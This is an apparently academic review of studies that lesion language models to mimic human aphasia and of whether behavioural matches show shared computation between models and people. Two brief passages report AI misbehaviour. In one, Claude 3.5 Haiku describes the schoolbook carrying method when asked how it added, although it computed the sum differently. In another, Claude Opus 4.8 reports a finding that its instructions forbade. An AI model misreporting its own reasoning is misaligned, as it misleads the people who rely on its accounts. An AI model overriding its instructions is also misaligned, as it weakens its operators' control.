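Clinicians divide aphasia into several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small grammatical words and endings, but understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, and have trouble understanding others. Anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly makes it hard to find words.

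Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that they produced deficits like those of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in two models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary transformer, while each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token.

To decide what to damage, they trained a copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia, and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. They ranked the components by how much each contributed to this training. Then they lesioned the top-ranked ones, up to 2% of the total, by silencing them or overwriting their weights with random numbers.

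The researchers tested the models with a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery. This standard clinical test is scored out of 100, and a score below 93.8 is classified as aphasia. Larger lesions lowered the score more, and lesions to the chosen components did more harm than random lesions of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model."

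This is reasonable evidence that the chosen components matter more for language than random ones do. As evidence of aphasia, it is much weaker:

- The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough for a "diagnosis".
- The score measures how severe a deficit is, not what type it is. In OLMo, large Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores.
- A classifier could usually tell Broca-like text from Wernicke-like text, but the text came from models trained to imitate patients, not from the lesioned ones.
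- The components that help a model imitate patients may not be the ones whose loss would make it speak like them.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared lesioned models with people symptom by symptom. They lesioned five models with about 1 billion weights each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. They repeated this for seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. The lesioned models answered 20 prompts, giving 112,426 outputs. The human data were 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. An automatic scorer checked the model outputs and the AphasiaBank texts for the same symptoms.

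| Symptom | Patients and controls | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. Speech-language specialists rated 306 of the human texts and 255 of the models' texts. Thirty-three pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with three in the models' texts. Only 50 of the human texts (16%) fitted the template for a classical syndrome, and none of the models' texts did. The low human figure supports Roll and colleagues' view that the classical types are too coarse to serve as the standard.

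A smaller test compared the probabilities that one model assigned to real patients' speech and to healthy speakers' speech. If a lesion made the model more like a patient, the gap between them should narrow. It stayed about the same with both of the lesions tested.

Their main comparison has a serious weakness, however. When the models wrote connected text, the group of symptoms that includes repetition loops and drifting off topic averaged 33.4% after lesions and 32.3% without them. The intact models already repeated themselves often, partly because they always chose the most likely next token. When one model instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a penalty for repetition, the loops caused by lesions to one feed-forward matrix disappeared. So the high rate of loops comes mostly from the models' small size and how they generate text, not from damage.

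Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers also had almost no effect, so the averages mix damaged models with nearly intact ones. This could make human symptoms look rarer than they are in models with real damage, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between models and people. Even if only one lesion in five had any effect, the observed 0.3% rate of trouble finding words would mean a rate of about 1.5% in the affected outputs, still far below the human rate of 22.2%. The scarcity of human symptoms is therefore better evidence of a difference between models and people than the abundance of loops.

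### Searching for a resemblance

Roll and colleagues also compared each of the six human groups with lesions to each of the seven matrices, 42 comparisons in all, to find the best matches. The best matches for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia looked fairly good (similarities of 0.67 and 0.59, where 1 means profiles of the same shape). But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only one match remained, between anomic aphasia and lesions to an attention matrix called the key matrix (0.81). The same lesions were also the best match for healthy speakers (0.70).

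*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much more thorough search. The researchers trained a classifier to sort text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for anomic and conduction aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning garbled output unlike human speech. It was right about 83.3% of the texts they had held back from training. They then used it to choose which attention heads to ablate while a model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich:

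1. Ablate each head separately, and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier assigns the resulting text to the target type.
2. Ablate the heads together, adding them in that order, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore every head that isn't needed to stay above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven models, two tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). Methods that used patients' transcripts instead of the classifier to choose lesions succeeded in 2 to 10. In one success, ablating 101 heads made Llama-2-13B-chat begin the Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The resemblance is not just a quirk of the classifier, because human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

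But a resemblance found by searching is weak evidence that models and people share an organisation. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that they do. After a match, the odds of $S$ are

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not } S \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid S)}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose researchers choose one lesion in advance, and it has a 50% chance of producing Broca-like speech if the organisation is shared and a 2% chance if it isn't. A match then multiplies the odds by 25. Now suppose that they search until something matches, and the search would succeed 95% of the time if the organisation is shared and 90% of the time if it isn't. A match now multiplies the odds by only 1.06. (These figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.)

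A high success rate is quite plausible even without any shared organisation, because there are so many lesions to choose from. The smallest of the seven models has 128 attention heads, which can form about $3 \times 10^{38}$ different sets. A search can also exploit errors in the measure it optimises. Some lesions made Llama-2-13B-chat write a few letters followed by a long run of invisible characters, and the classifier gave one such answer, "tOoOO", a 70% probability of being Broca's aphasia. The researchers noticed this and excluded answers that were very short when invisible characters weren't counted. A useful control would be to run the same search for a style unrelated to brain damage, such as sports commentary. If that also succeeded nine times out of ten, the success with aphasia would be very weak evidence of shared organisation.

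Wang and colleagues' results have a milder form of the problem, because they used patients' speech to choose the components. Han and colleagues largely avoid it by selecting neurons for each task separately, without using the domains, and only afterwards checking whether tasks in the same domain shared neurons.

The best evidence from a search comes from tests that the search itself did not try to pass. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, these mostly count against a human-like organisation:

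- **Location:** Neurologists traditionally link Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia to damage in different areas. In the models, Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was three times what chance would give.
- **New topics:** The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, although nearly all the lesions did some damage there. A person with Broca's aphasia still has it when the conversation turns from Cinderella to sandwiches.
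- **Partial repair:** Restoring one head usually ended the resemblance, which is no surprise, because the search kept only heads it needed. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and only 13% as healthy speech.

The researchers also tried steering the models with a vector built from transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. Steering carried over to new prompts much better than lesions did. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. However, because the vector was derived from patients' speech, its success suggests that models represent what aphasic speech is like, as they presumably do for many other styles, and a model can imitate a style without breaking down the way a patient does.

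### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two lines of research compare models and people at different levels of detail. Han and colleagues ask whether language is separate from reasoning, while the aphasia research compares the ways language itself can fail. A model could therefore separate language from reasoning as people do, even if its language breaks down quite differently from theirs.

The two studies can also detect different kinds of failure. Han and colleagues mostly compare the probabilities of two possible continuations, so a repetition loop can't show up in their scores. Roll and colleagues let a lesioned model write up to 80 tokens, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token. In Han and colleagues' one example of longer writing, Qwen2.5-32B made grammatical errors but correctly explained how heat affects a rubber band after they zeroed its language neurons.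 After they zeroed its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. These results resemble a textbook double dissociation, but they come from a single question and from zeroing the top 5% of neurons, where the domains overlap much more than in the main results.

Model size may also matter, but none of these studies separates its effect from the other differences. The clearest domains appear in models with at least 24 billion weights, while Roll and colleagues' main results come from models with about 1 billion. In a 7-billion-weight model, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Larger models may have more backup components, or the same lesion may affect a smaller fraction of the network.

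Above all, the studies use very different standards for a match:

| Study | Model size (billions of weights) | What counts as a match with people |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Up to 13 | Removing units that respond to sentences harms language more than removing random units |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 | Formal tasks share more with one another than with functional tasks |
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 | Tasks share more neurons within the expected domains than between them |
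| Wang and colleagues | 7 (OLMoE) | Targeted lesions lower a clinical score more than random ones |
| Roll and colleagues | About 1 | The same symptoms occur at similar rates and in similar combinations |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | 0.8 to 13 | A classifier gives the target type a probability above 0.5 |

Roll and colleagues' standard is by far the hardest to meet. A model could meet Han and colleagues' standard even if its domains overlapped a good deal and worked nothing like their human counterparts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also describes a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) that compared fairly detailed profiles and did find a match. They lesioned models that process both images and text, and reproduced the mix of errors that individual patients made when naming pictures. But naming a picture takes a single word, which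 leaves little room for the loops and drift that set the models apart from people in longer text.

On present evidence, the best-supported similarity between lesioned models and people is the broad division between language and other abilities, while the case for human-like aphasia is weak. To test both at once, researchers could take one of Han and colleagues' large models, choose neurons for their role in grammar before seeing any patient's speech, ablate them, and have the model write on many topics. If its errors resembled Broca's aphasia across those topics while its reasoning stayed intact, the match would be hard to attribute to the search.

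## Does similar behaviour show shared computation?

Different procedures can give the same answers, as the two algorithms for XOR do, so similar answers alone don't show that a model and a person use the same procedure. Most comparisons between language models and people use undamaged models. Researchers give a model a test that psychologists wrote for people, find that it answers much as people do, and conclude that it reaches its answers in the same way.

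*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) mentions the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program finds the tenth number by starting at the beginning and keeping track of the last two numbers. Another finds it by computing the ninth and the eighth, finds the ninth by computing the eighth again and the seventh, and so on. The two programs always give the same answer. But the first needs 8 additions for the tenth number and 18 for the twentieth, while the second needs 54 and 6,764, because it computes the same numbers repeatedly.

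Timing the programs would tell them apart. For the same reason, psychologists treat response times and mistakes as clues to people's mental steps. Similar behaviour can therefore be evidence of a shared procedure, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is.

### How much is a match worth?

Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a model and people share a computation, and $M$ the finding that their behaviour matches on some test. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $S$ after a match:

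$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

As an invented example, suppose that $S$ has a prior probability of 0.2 and that a shared computation would produce a match with probability 0.9. If an unshared computation would produce a match with probability 0.6, then observing a match raises the probability of $S$ to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. The table shows how much this result changes when the 0.6 is varied.

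| Chance of a match if the computation is *not* shared | Probability of $S$ after a match | Probability of $S$ after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

As in the searches for aphasia-like lesions, a match in behaviour is stronger evidence of shared computation when fewer other methods would produce it. Correct answers are usually weak evidence, since every working method of addition gives 95 for 36 + 59. An unusual mistake or a distinctive pattern of timing is stronger evidence because most other methods wouldn't produce it.

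In the middle row, failing the test changes the probability far more than passing it does. Easy tests are mainly useful for ruling out a shared computation.

Many weak matches can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent matches of the 0.6 kind would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.94. But if a single cause other than shared computation explains all ten, they provide little more evidence than one match.

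Some critics reject the inference altogether. Murphy and colleagues, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), cite Guest and Martin (2023) for the charge that research on language models often affirms the consequent. The fallacy is to argue that because a model that works as people do would behave as they do, a model that behaves as they do must work as they do. The critics are right that matching behaviour can't prove that a model works as people do, but it can still be evidence for it, except in cases like the first row of the table, where a match is equally likely whether or not the model works that way.

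Predicting brain activity raises the same problem. Futrell and Mahowald point out that language models' internal activity predicts activity in the brain's language areas. Murphy and colleagues reply that much of this success may come from confounds, such as how fast the words arrive and where they fall in the text. A brain and a model can both register a word's position without processing the word in the same way. Bowers and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that vision networks can predict human responses and brain signals while having little in common with human vision.

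### People wrote the training text

Because language models learn from text that people wrote, they can copy a human pattern without sharing its cause. If writers sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are", a model trained on their text will learn to give "are" some probability there. The model would seem to lose track of the subject as people do, but its predictions could just reflect how often the mistake occurs in the training text.

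Some experiments remove the pattern being tested from the training text. Futrell and Mahowald describe one by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which the verb always came right next to its subject. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Such text perfectly fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The models mostly learned to agree with the subject, as people do. They can't have copied that choice from examples, so this match is much stronger evidence of shared computation than the same match in a model trained on ordinary text. It doesn't show how the models find the subject, however.

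A model's mistakes can also show that it relies on patterns in text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, describe tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. If the experimenters had used only round numbers, GPT-4 would have looked as though it counted the way people do. Newer models count much better.

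Other matches are hard to explain by copying but have a simple explanation other than shared computation. GPT-4 and people both give probabilities that don't add up properly. When asked repeatedly about the same event, both also vary most in their estimates for events of middling probability. People rarely write down how much their own estimates vary, so the model is unlikely to have learned this pattern from text. But estimates between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at either end. Because of this limit, many noisy systems with nothing else in common should show a similar pattern.

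### Mistakes and timing

Ku and colleagues' best example involves models that process images as well as text. Like people, these models easily find an object that differs from all the others in one feature, such as colour. They do worse when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares, and worse still as the number of objects grows. They also make mistakes like reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle.

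Ku and colleagues attribute this to interference. A system that processes several objects at once, and uses the same representation of "red" for all of them, will sometimes attach a feature to the wrong object. Such a system should make more mistakes when objects share more features, and the models' error rates followed this pattern. This is good evidence for a shared principle, because captions written by people seldom contain such mistakes. But the principle is very general and should hold for any system that reuses features and processes objects in parallel, whatever else it does.

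Timing is harder to compare, since a transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tracked how the favoured answer changes from layer to layer by applying the model's final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers. One task asked for capitals such as that of Illinois, where the correct answer (Springfield) competes with a bigger city (Chicago). On these questions, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the bigger city in its middle layers and the capital later on. GPT-2 favoured the bigger city throughout, and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 favoured the capital throughout.

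Hu and colleagues recorded every keystroke as 56 people typed answers to the same questions. Across several tasks, adding measures of what happened between a model's layers to its final output often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. Larger models didn't always predict people's behaviour better, and they predicted it less well when the task was to sort animals into categories, such as deciding whether a whale is a mammal or a fish.

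A pattern of hesitation is harder to learn from text than an answer, so this match is some evidence of shared computation. But Chicago is more familiar than Springfield, both to people and to a model trained on their writing. That alone could make the question hard for both, even if they reject the wrong answer in different ways. Hu and colleagues also measured the layers without changing them, so we don't know whether the early preference for Chicago affects the final answer.

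Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, instead used the length of the working that reasoning models write before they answer as a rough measure of effort. Arthur showed 120 people and seven such models the beginning and end of very short stories and asked which of two events best explained what had happened in between. The models wrote more on the stories that took people longer. After adjusting for the length of the text, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so the models' effort accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation in people's times. The correlation for a model without special training in reasoning was 0.20.

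People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People were right 82.5% of the time on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time, which is about chance, on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories instead of recalling memorised answers. That seems plausible, but some of the stories may be ambiguous. If a story's two explanations are about equally good, any person or model that thinks about them will take a long time and end up guessing, whatever method they use. Arthur also says that the alignment between people and models "is not a mechanistic thesis".

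Reading times are an even clearer example of how a close match can leave the mechanism open. People slow down at unexpected words, and the probabilities that language models give those words predict the slowing quite well. Predictive coding is a theory in which the brain predicts its input and responds to the errors. Nair and Phillips (2026) point out in *Across the Levels of Analysis* that a model based on this theory predicts natural reading about as well as language models of similar size. Two different mechanisms therefore fit the same data. Word probabilities are worse at predicting finer details, such as how readers respond when a sentence reverses who did what to whom. The two kinds of mechanism are most likely to differ in their predictions about those details.

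### The same computation at which level?

In the 1980s the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. If we say that two systems share a computation, meaning that they perform the same operations on matching representations, we are making a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, not his computational level, despite the similar name.

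Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if systems with different internal workings can perform it. Several algorithms can add two numbers, and a brain and a computer chip can run the same algorithm. So two systems can match at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level, or match at both and differ only in implementation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model gets the same answer as a person who adds by carrying the 1, but computes it differently. When the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

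Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests the model learned to *explain* addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of *doing* addition. Its answer and its explanation therefore both matched people's, but neither revealed the steps it had used.

| Marr's level | A pupil using the school method | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same? |
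|---|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | Adds 36 and 59 | Adds 36 and 59 | Yes |
| **Algorithmic** | Adds the units, carries the 1, adds the tens | Estimates the sum and finds its last digit in parallel, then combines them | No |
| **Implementation** | Neurons | A transformer running on computer chips | No |

The "no" in the middle row depends on which person we compare with Claude. An adult adding in their head might turn 59 into 60 and then subtract 1, or might estimate first and adjust. Some adults may well use a method closer to Claude's than to the one taught in school, but we can't learn how many by examining Claude. The "no" also depends on how detailed our description of the algorithm is. The pupil and the model both work out the last digit separately from the size of the sum, so a vague enough description would fit them both.

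Other studies of model internals have found methods that look more human. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming line, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", became active before the line began. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses another of their cases, in which the researchers gave the model the symptoms of a pregnant woman in pain. Features for pre-eclampsia, a likely diagnosis, became active alongside features for rival diagnoses, and then activated features for symptoms that would confirm pre-eclampsia. The paper compares this to how doctors weigh several possible diagnoses.

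These findings are much better evidence about the model than its poems or medical answers would be, especially in the rhyming case, where an intervention changed the outcome. They still have limits. Lindsey and colleagues trace the model's steps in a simplified replacement network and then test the results on the original. They say this gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. The evidence about humans is also weak, because it rests on people's own reports that they plan rhymes and weigh up diagnoses. Nobody measured poets or doctors on the same tasks.

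### A human-like lapse

People who concentrate on one thing can miss something else in plain sight. In one experiment, about half of those counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In a later one, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla the experimenters had added to the image. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness and usually explain it by the limited capacity of human attention.

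*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) found something similar in language models. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report everything significant, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in only 8% of cases, and the best of the four models did so in 53%. In a test with images, the models counted ribs on scans to which Shin had added a yellow star. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, though it nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw.

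Shin doesn't think the cause is the same as in people. A transformer has no comparable limit on its attention, and the models could report the second finding when the instructions allowed it. Shin suggests that a narrow request limits what the model includes in its answer. In one experiment, a single question about the nodule produced the shortest answers, which almost never mentioned the second finding. When asked further questions, two of the models gave longer answers and began to mention it again. We would expect the opposite if each extra question used up a limited supply of attention.

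This is a reasonable interpretation, but it rests entirely on prompts and answers, since Shin didn't examine any model's internals. A model that reports the collapsed lung under open instructions can detect it, but it may process the scan differently when the question is narrow. One newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually reported the finding even when the instructions forbade it, so a narrow request didn't stop that model from detecting it. To learn whether the models that left it out had also detected it, we would need to look for the finding in their activations during the narrow task.

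The models' lapse may also differ from the human one. Shin's strictest instruction told the models to report only the nodule, and all four obeyed every time. A person who obeyed the same instruction might still have seen the collapsed lung. Shin replies that an instruction narrows attention in the human experiments too, but people who miss the gorilla were never told not to report it. The request for a detailed work-up is a fairer comparison, and there the models differed widely.

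### Should we expect models and people to converge?

Futrell and Mahowald think there are good reasons to expect similar mechanisms, and their first example is vision. Engineers trained networks to recognise objects without trying to imitate the brain. The early layers still came to detect edges, as early visual areas do, and later layers resembled later stages of primate vision.

To explain this, Futrell and Mahowald borrow the contravariance principle from Cao and Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions. A hard one has to satisfy many constraints at once, so it probably has few, and any two systems that solve it are likely to have found similar ones. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language is a hard problem in this sense. If so, language models would be unlikely to succeed *without* sharing something with people, and their success would be strong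 evidence. (The addition case doesn't count against this, because addition is easy.)

Their critics think a match is easy to get. Some compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to model the planets' motion. An astronomer can fit almost any path with enough epicycles, so a good fit is no evidence of why planets move as they do. Murphy and colleagues accept the comparison, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two sides disagree mainly about the probability of a match when the computation isn't shared.

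The epicycle argument is too strong because networks, unlike epicycles, are more likely to learn some of the rules they could fit than others. In the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, both rules fitted the training text perfectly, but the models were more likely to learn the one people use.

Resnik objects that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very different subproblems, so the constraints may not combine to force a single solution. Evolution also provides counterexamples. Sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik then imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and thinks we would have no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Medical researchers choose animals for biological similarities they already know about, rather than for similar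 behaviour. They study tumours in mice because mice share the relevant genetic pathways with us, and influenza in ferrets because ferrets' lungs share the relevant features with ours.

In April 2026 Futrell and Mahowald replied to Resnik and other commentators in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They think researchers have exaggerated the division of language into subproblems, and they cite evidence that people process grammar and meaning together. They would also be delighted to study the aliens. They say dolphin scientists would learn a great deal about finding prey if they could study sharks, even if sharks did it differently.

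That is a good argument for studying language models, but it no longer depends on a shared mechanism. The dolphin scientists would learn what other systems can find prey, not how dolphins do it. Resnik also recommends language models as tools, so the two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Futrell and Mahowald themselves accept that convergence might not happen even if it is possible in theory.

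The contravariance principle also assumes that both systems face the same problem. A transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its input, while a listener hears one word at a time and soon forgets the exact wording. Children also learn from far less language than a model. These limits on memory and experience may prevent people from using solutions that a transformer can use.

Subject-verb agreement is one of the more promising cases for convergence. According to Futrell and Mahowald, transformers handle it much as a leading theory says people do. In that theory, a reader who reaches the verb searches memory for a noun with the right features, so "are" would prompt a search for a plural subject such as "keys". The transformer architecture almost guarantees a general resemblance, because attention is the only way a transformer can get information from an earlier word. Any transformer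 that gets agreement right across intervening words will therefore seem to be searching its memory. The theory makes riskier predictions about when the search will fail, for example when a second noun has some of the features the reader is looking for. If a model's attention went to the wrong noun in the same sentences where readers' searches fail, that would be much harder to explain by the architecture alone.

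## What would carry a finding from a model to people?

Biologists often study model organisms, such as rats and fruit flies, to learn about other species. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that neuroscientists should treat language models similarly. Like a mouse, a language model is a complex system that nobody designed to test a theory of the brain, and researchers have to find out how it works before they can learn much about people from it. Biologists have long had to justify applying findings from rats to people, so their methods may help researchers do the same with findings from language models.

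### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose researchers establish that a language model chooses the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" by searching back for the subject. The finding applies to people if people use the same mechanism. But to know that, the researchers would have to know how people choose the verb, and then they would no longer need the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

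Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states it as a causal chain. Suppose X causes Y in a model organism by way of Z:

$$X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

We could check that the same chain exists in people by showing that, in people, X leads to Z and Z leads to Y. But that would already show that X causes Y in people, so the model organism would have added nothing.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that if we assume two systems are alike unless we know of a relevant difference, extrapolation is easiest to justify when we know least about them. According to *Models and mechanisms*, a better method must explain both how extrapolation can work despite causally relevant differences and how we can judge a model suitable when we have only limited information about people.

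Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the steps of a process in the model organism, then compare the organism with people only at the steps where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People who had consumed aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Since testing aflatoxins on people would be unethical, researchers had to find out whether people are more like rats or mice.

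Researchers compared how mice, rats and people break down the poison. The first stage was similar in all three. In the next stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats, the remaining poison attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

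Steel also recommends looking for a bottleneck, a late step that every effect of the cause has to pass through. If the poison changes that step in people, then no difference at an earlier step can have blocked it. (Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Reiss, doubts that the aflatoxin research really escaped the circle.)

### Comparing a transformer with a brain

Biologists knew which steps to compare in the aflatoxin case because rats, mice and people all have livers that process poisons in related ways. Nobody knows which part of the brain, if any, corresponds to an attention head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) argues similarly that animals' shared evolutionary history limits which features of one species can represent those of another, and neural networks share no such history with us.

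A more serious difficulty is that the aflatoxin researchers wanted to know *whether* the poison causes cancer, while psychologists want to know *how* people choose a verb. A bottleneck helps with the first kind of question because earlier differences don't matter if the effect gets through anyway. The second kind is about those earlier steps. Researchers therefore have to compare a model with people at the step where the rival mechanisms differ, for example where one searches memory for the subject and another keeps a running record of its number, rather than only at a later step.

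Khosrowi distinguishes explaining effects that have already occurred from predicting the effects of something new, and thinks Steel's method has more trouble with prediction. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, researchers can't tell from existing data what people there will do with one. People already produce verbs and make agreement errors, which gives psychologists an advantage because they can observe the process and test parts of it. An experiment on which nouns mislead people can serve the same purpose as the human cells in the aflatoxin research. It needs to test only the disputed step, so psychologists don't need a full account of how people produce sentences.

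### Three uses of a model

How much evidence researchers need depends on what they want the model to establish.

| Use | Example for agreement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Showing that a mechanism is possible** | A system can get agreement right without a running record of number | Strong evidence of how the model works; no data from people |
| **Proposing a hypothesis** | People may search for the subject when they need a verb | A prediction that rival accounts deny, and a test of it on people |
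| **Supporting a claim about people** | People do search for the subject | Separate evidence that people and the model match at the disputed step |

Showing that one system works in a certain way can refute the claim that no system could. Trott gives the example of a model trained only on text that performs a task as people do. This suggests that text is enough to learn the task, but people may still learn it from something else. Behaviour alone wouldn't show that the model lacks a running record, so researchers would have to intervene by looking for places where it could keep one and changing what they find there.

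A model doesn't have to resemble people at all to suggest hypotheses about them, because the evidence comes from testing those hypotheses later. Biologists use organisms the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on the roundworm *C. elegans* led to the discovery of apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, although the worm's usefulness did not come from mirroring human development.

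A model result counts as evidence about people in its own right only if the model is what biologists call a surrogate, which responds to manipulations as its target would. This is very hard to show for a language model because most interventions on activations have no counterpart in people. Lin makes a claim of this kind when describing "converging evidence" for shared principles. But Lin also says that work with language models should add to research on people rather than replace it, and needs careful validation against human data. By that standard, most current intervention findings are hypotheses about people.

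### Predicting patients' lesions from a model's errors

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, February 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect damaged models with damaged brains. It used brain scans and test results from people with aphasia after a stroke, 214 of whom had named pictures and 184 of whom had completed sentences. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into six types, such as related words ("goat" for a sheep), distorted words ("sheeb") and no response.

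They then fitted a regression for each of 24 brain areas, using a patient's percentages of each type of error to predict how much of the area was damaged. In patients left out of the fitting, errors in picture naming explained 26% of the variation in damage to the area they predicted best. The corresponding figure for sentence completion was 21%.

Next they damaged a 13-billion-weight model that processes images and text, by adding random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time. They did this at many strengths and kept the versions that made a reasonable mix of errors, 1,987 for naming and 2,228 for sentences. The comparison with patients had three steps:

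1. Put the damaged model's error percentages into the regression to get a predicted brain lesion.
2. Find the five patients whose error percentages were most similar to the model's, and average their real lesions.
3. Check whether the predicted lesion resembles this average more than it resembles the average for five random patients.

It did so for 67.1% of the damaged models in naming and 68.3% in sentence completion, where chance would give about half. The improvement over random patients was small: on average, the correlation rose by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

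This match is weak evidence of any similarity between the model and the brain, because the model contributes only a list of error percentages. The researchers used the same list to predict the lesion and to select the five patients, and they had fitted the final regression to data that included those patients. Almost any list within the human range, even an invented one, should therefore produce a better match than chance. Fridriksson and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee a match, but running it on invented percentages would show how much the result depends on the language model.

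They do acknowledge a related problem. The regression predicted damage in different brain areas for lists with many errors of meaning than for lists with many errors of sound. Patients show the same pattern, but the regression may simply have carried it over from their data.

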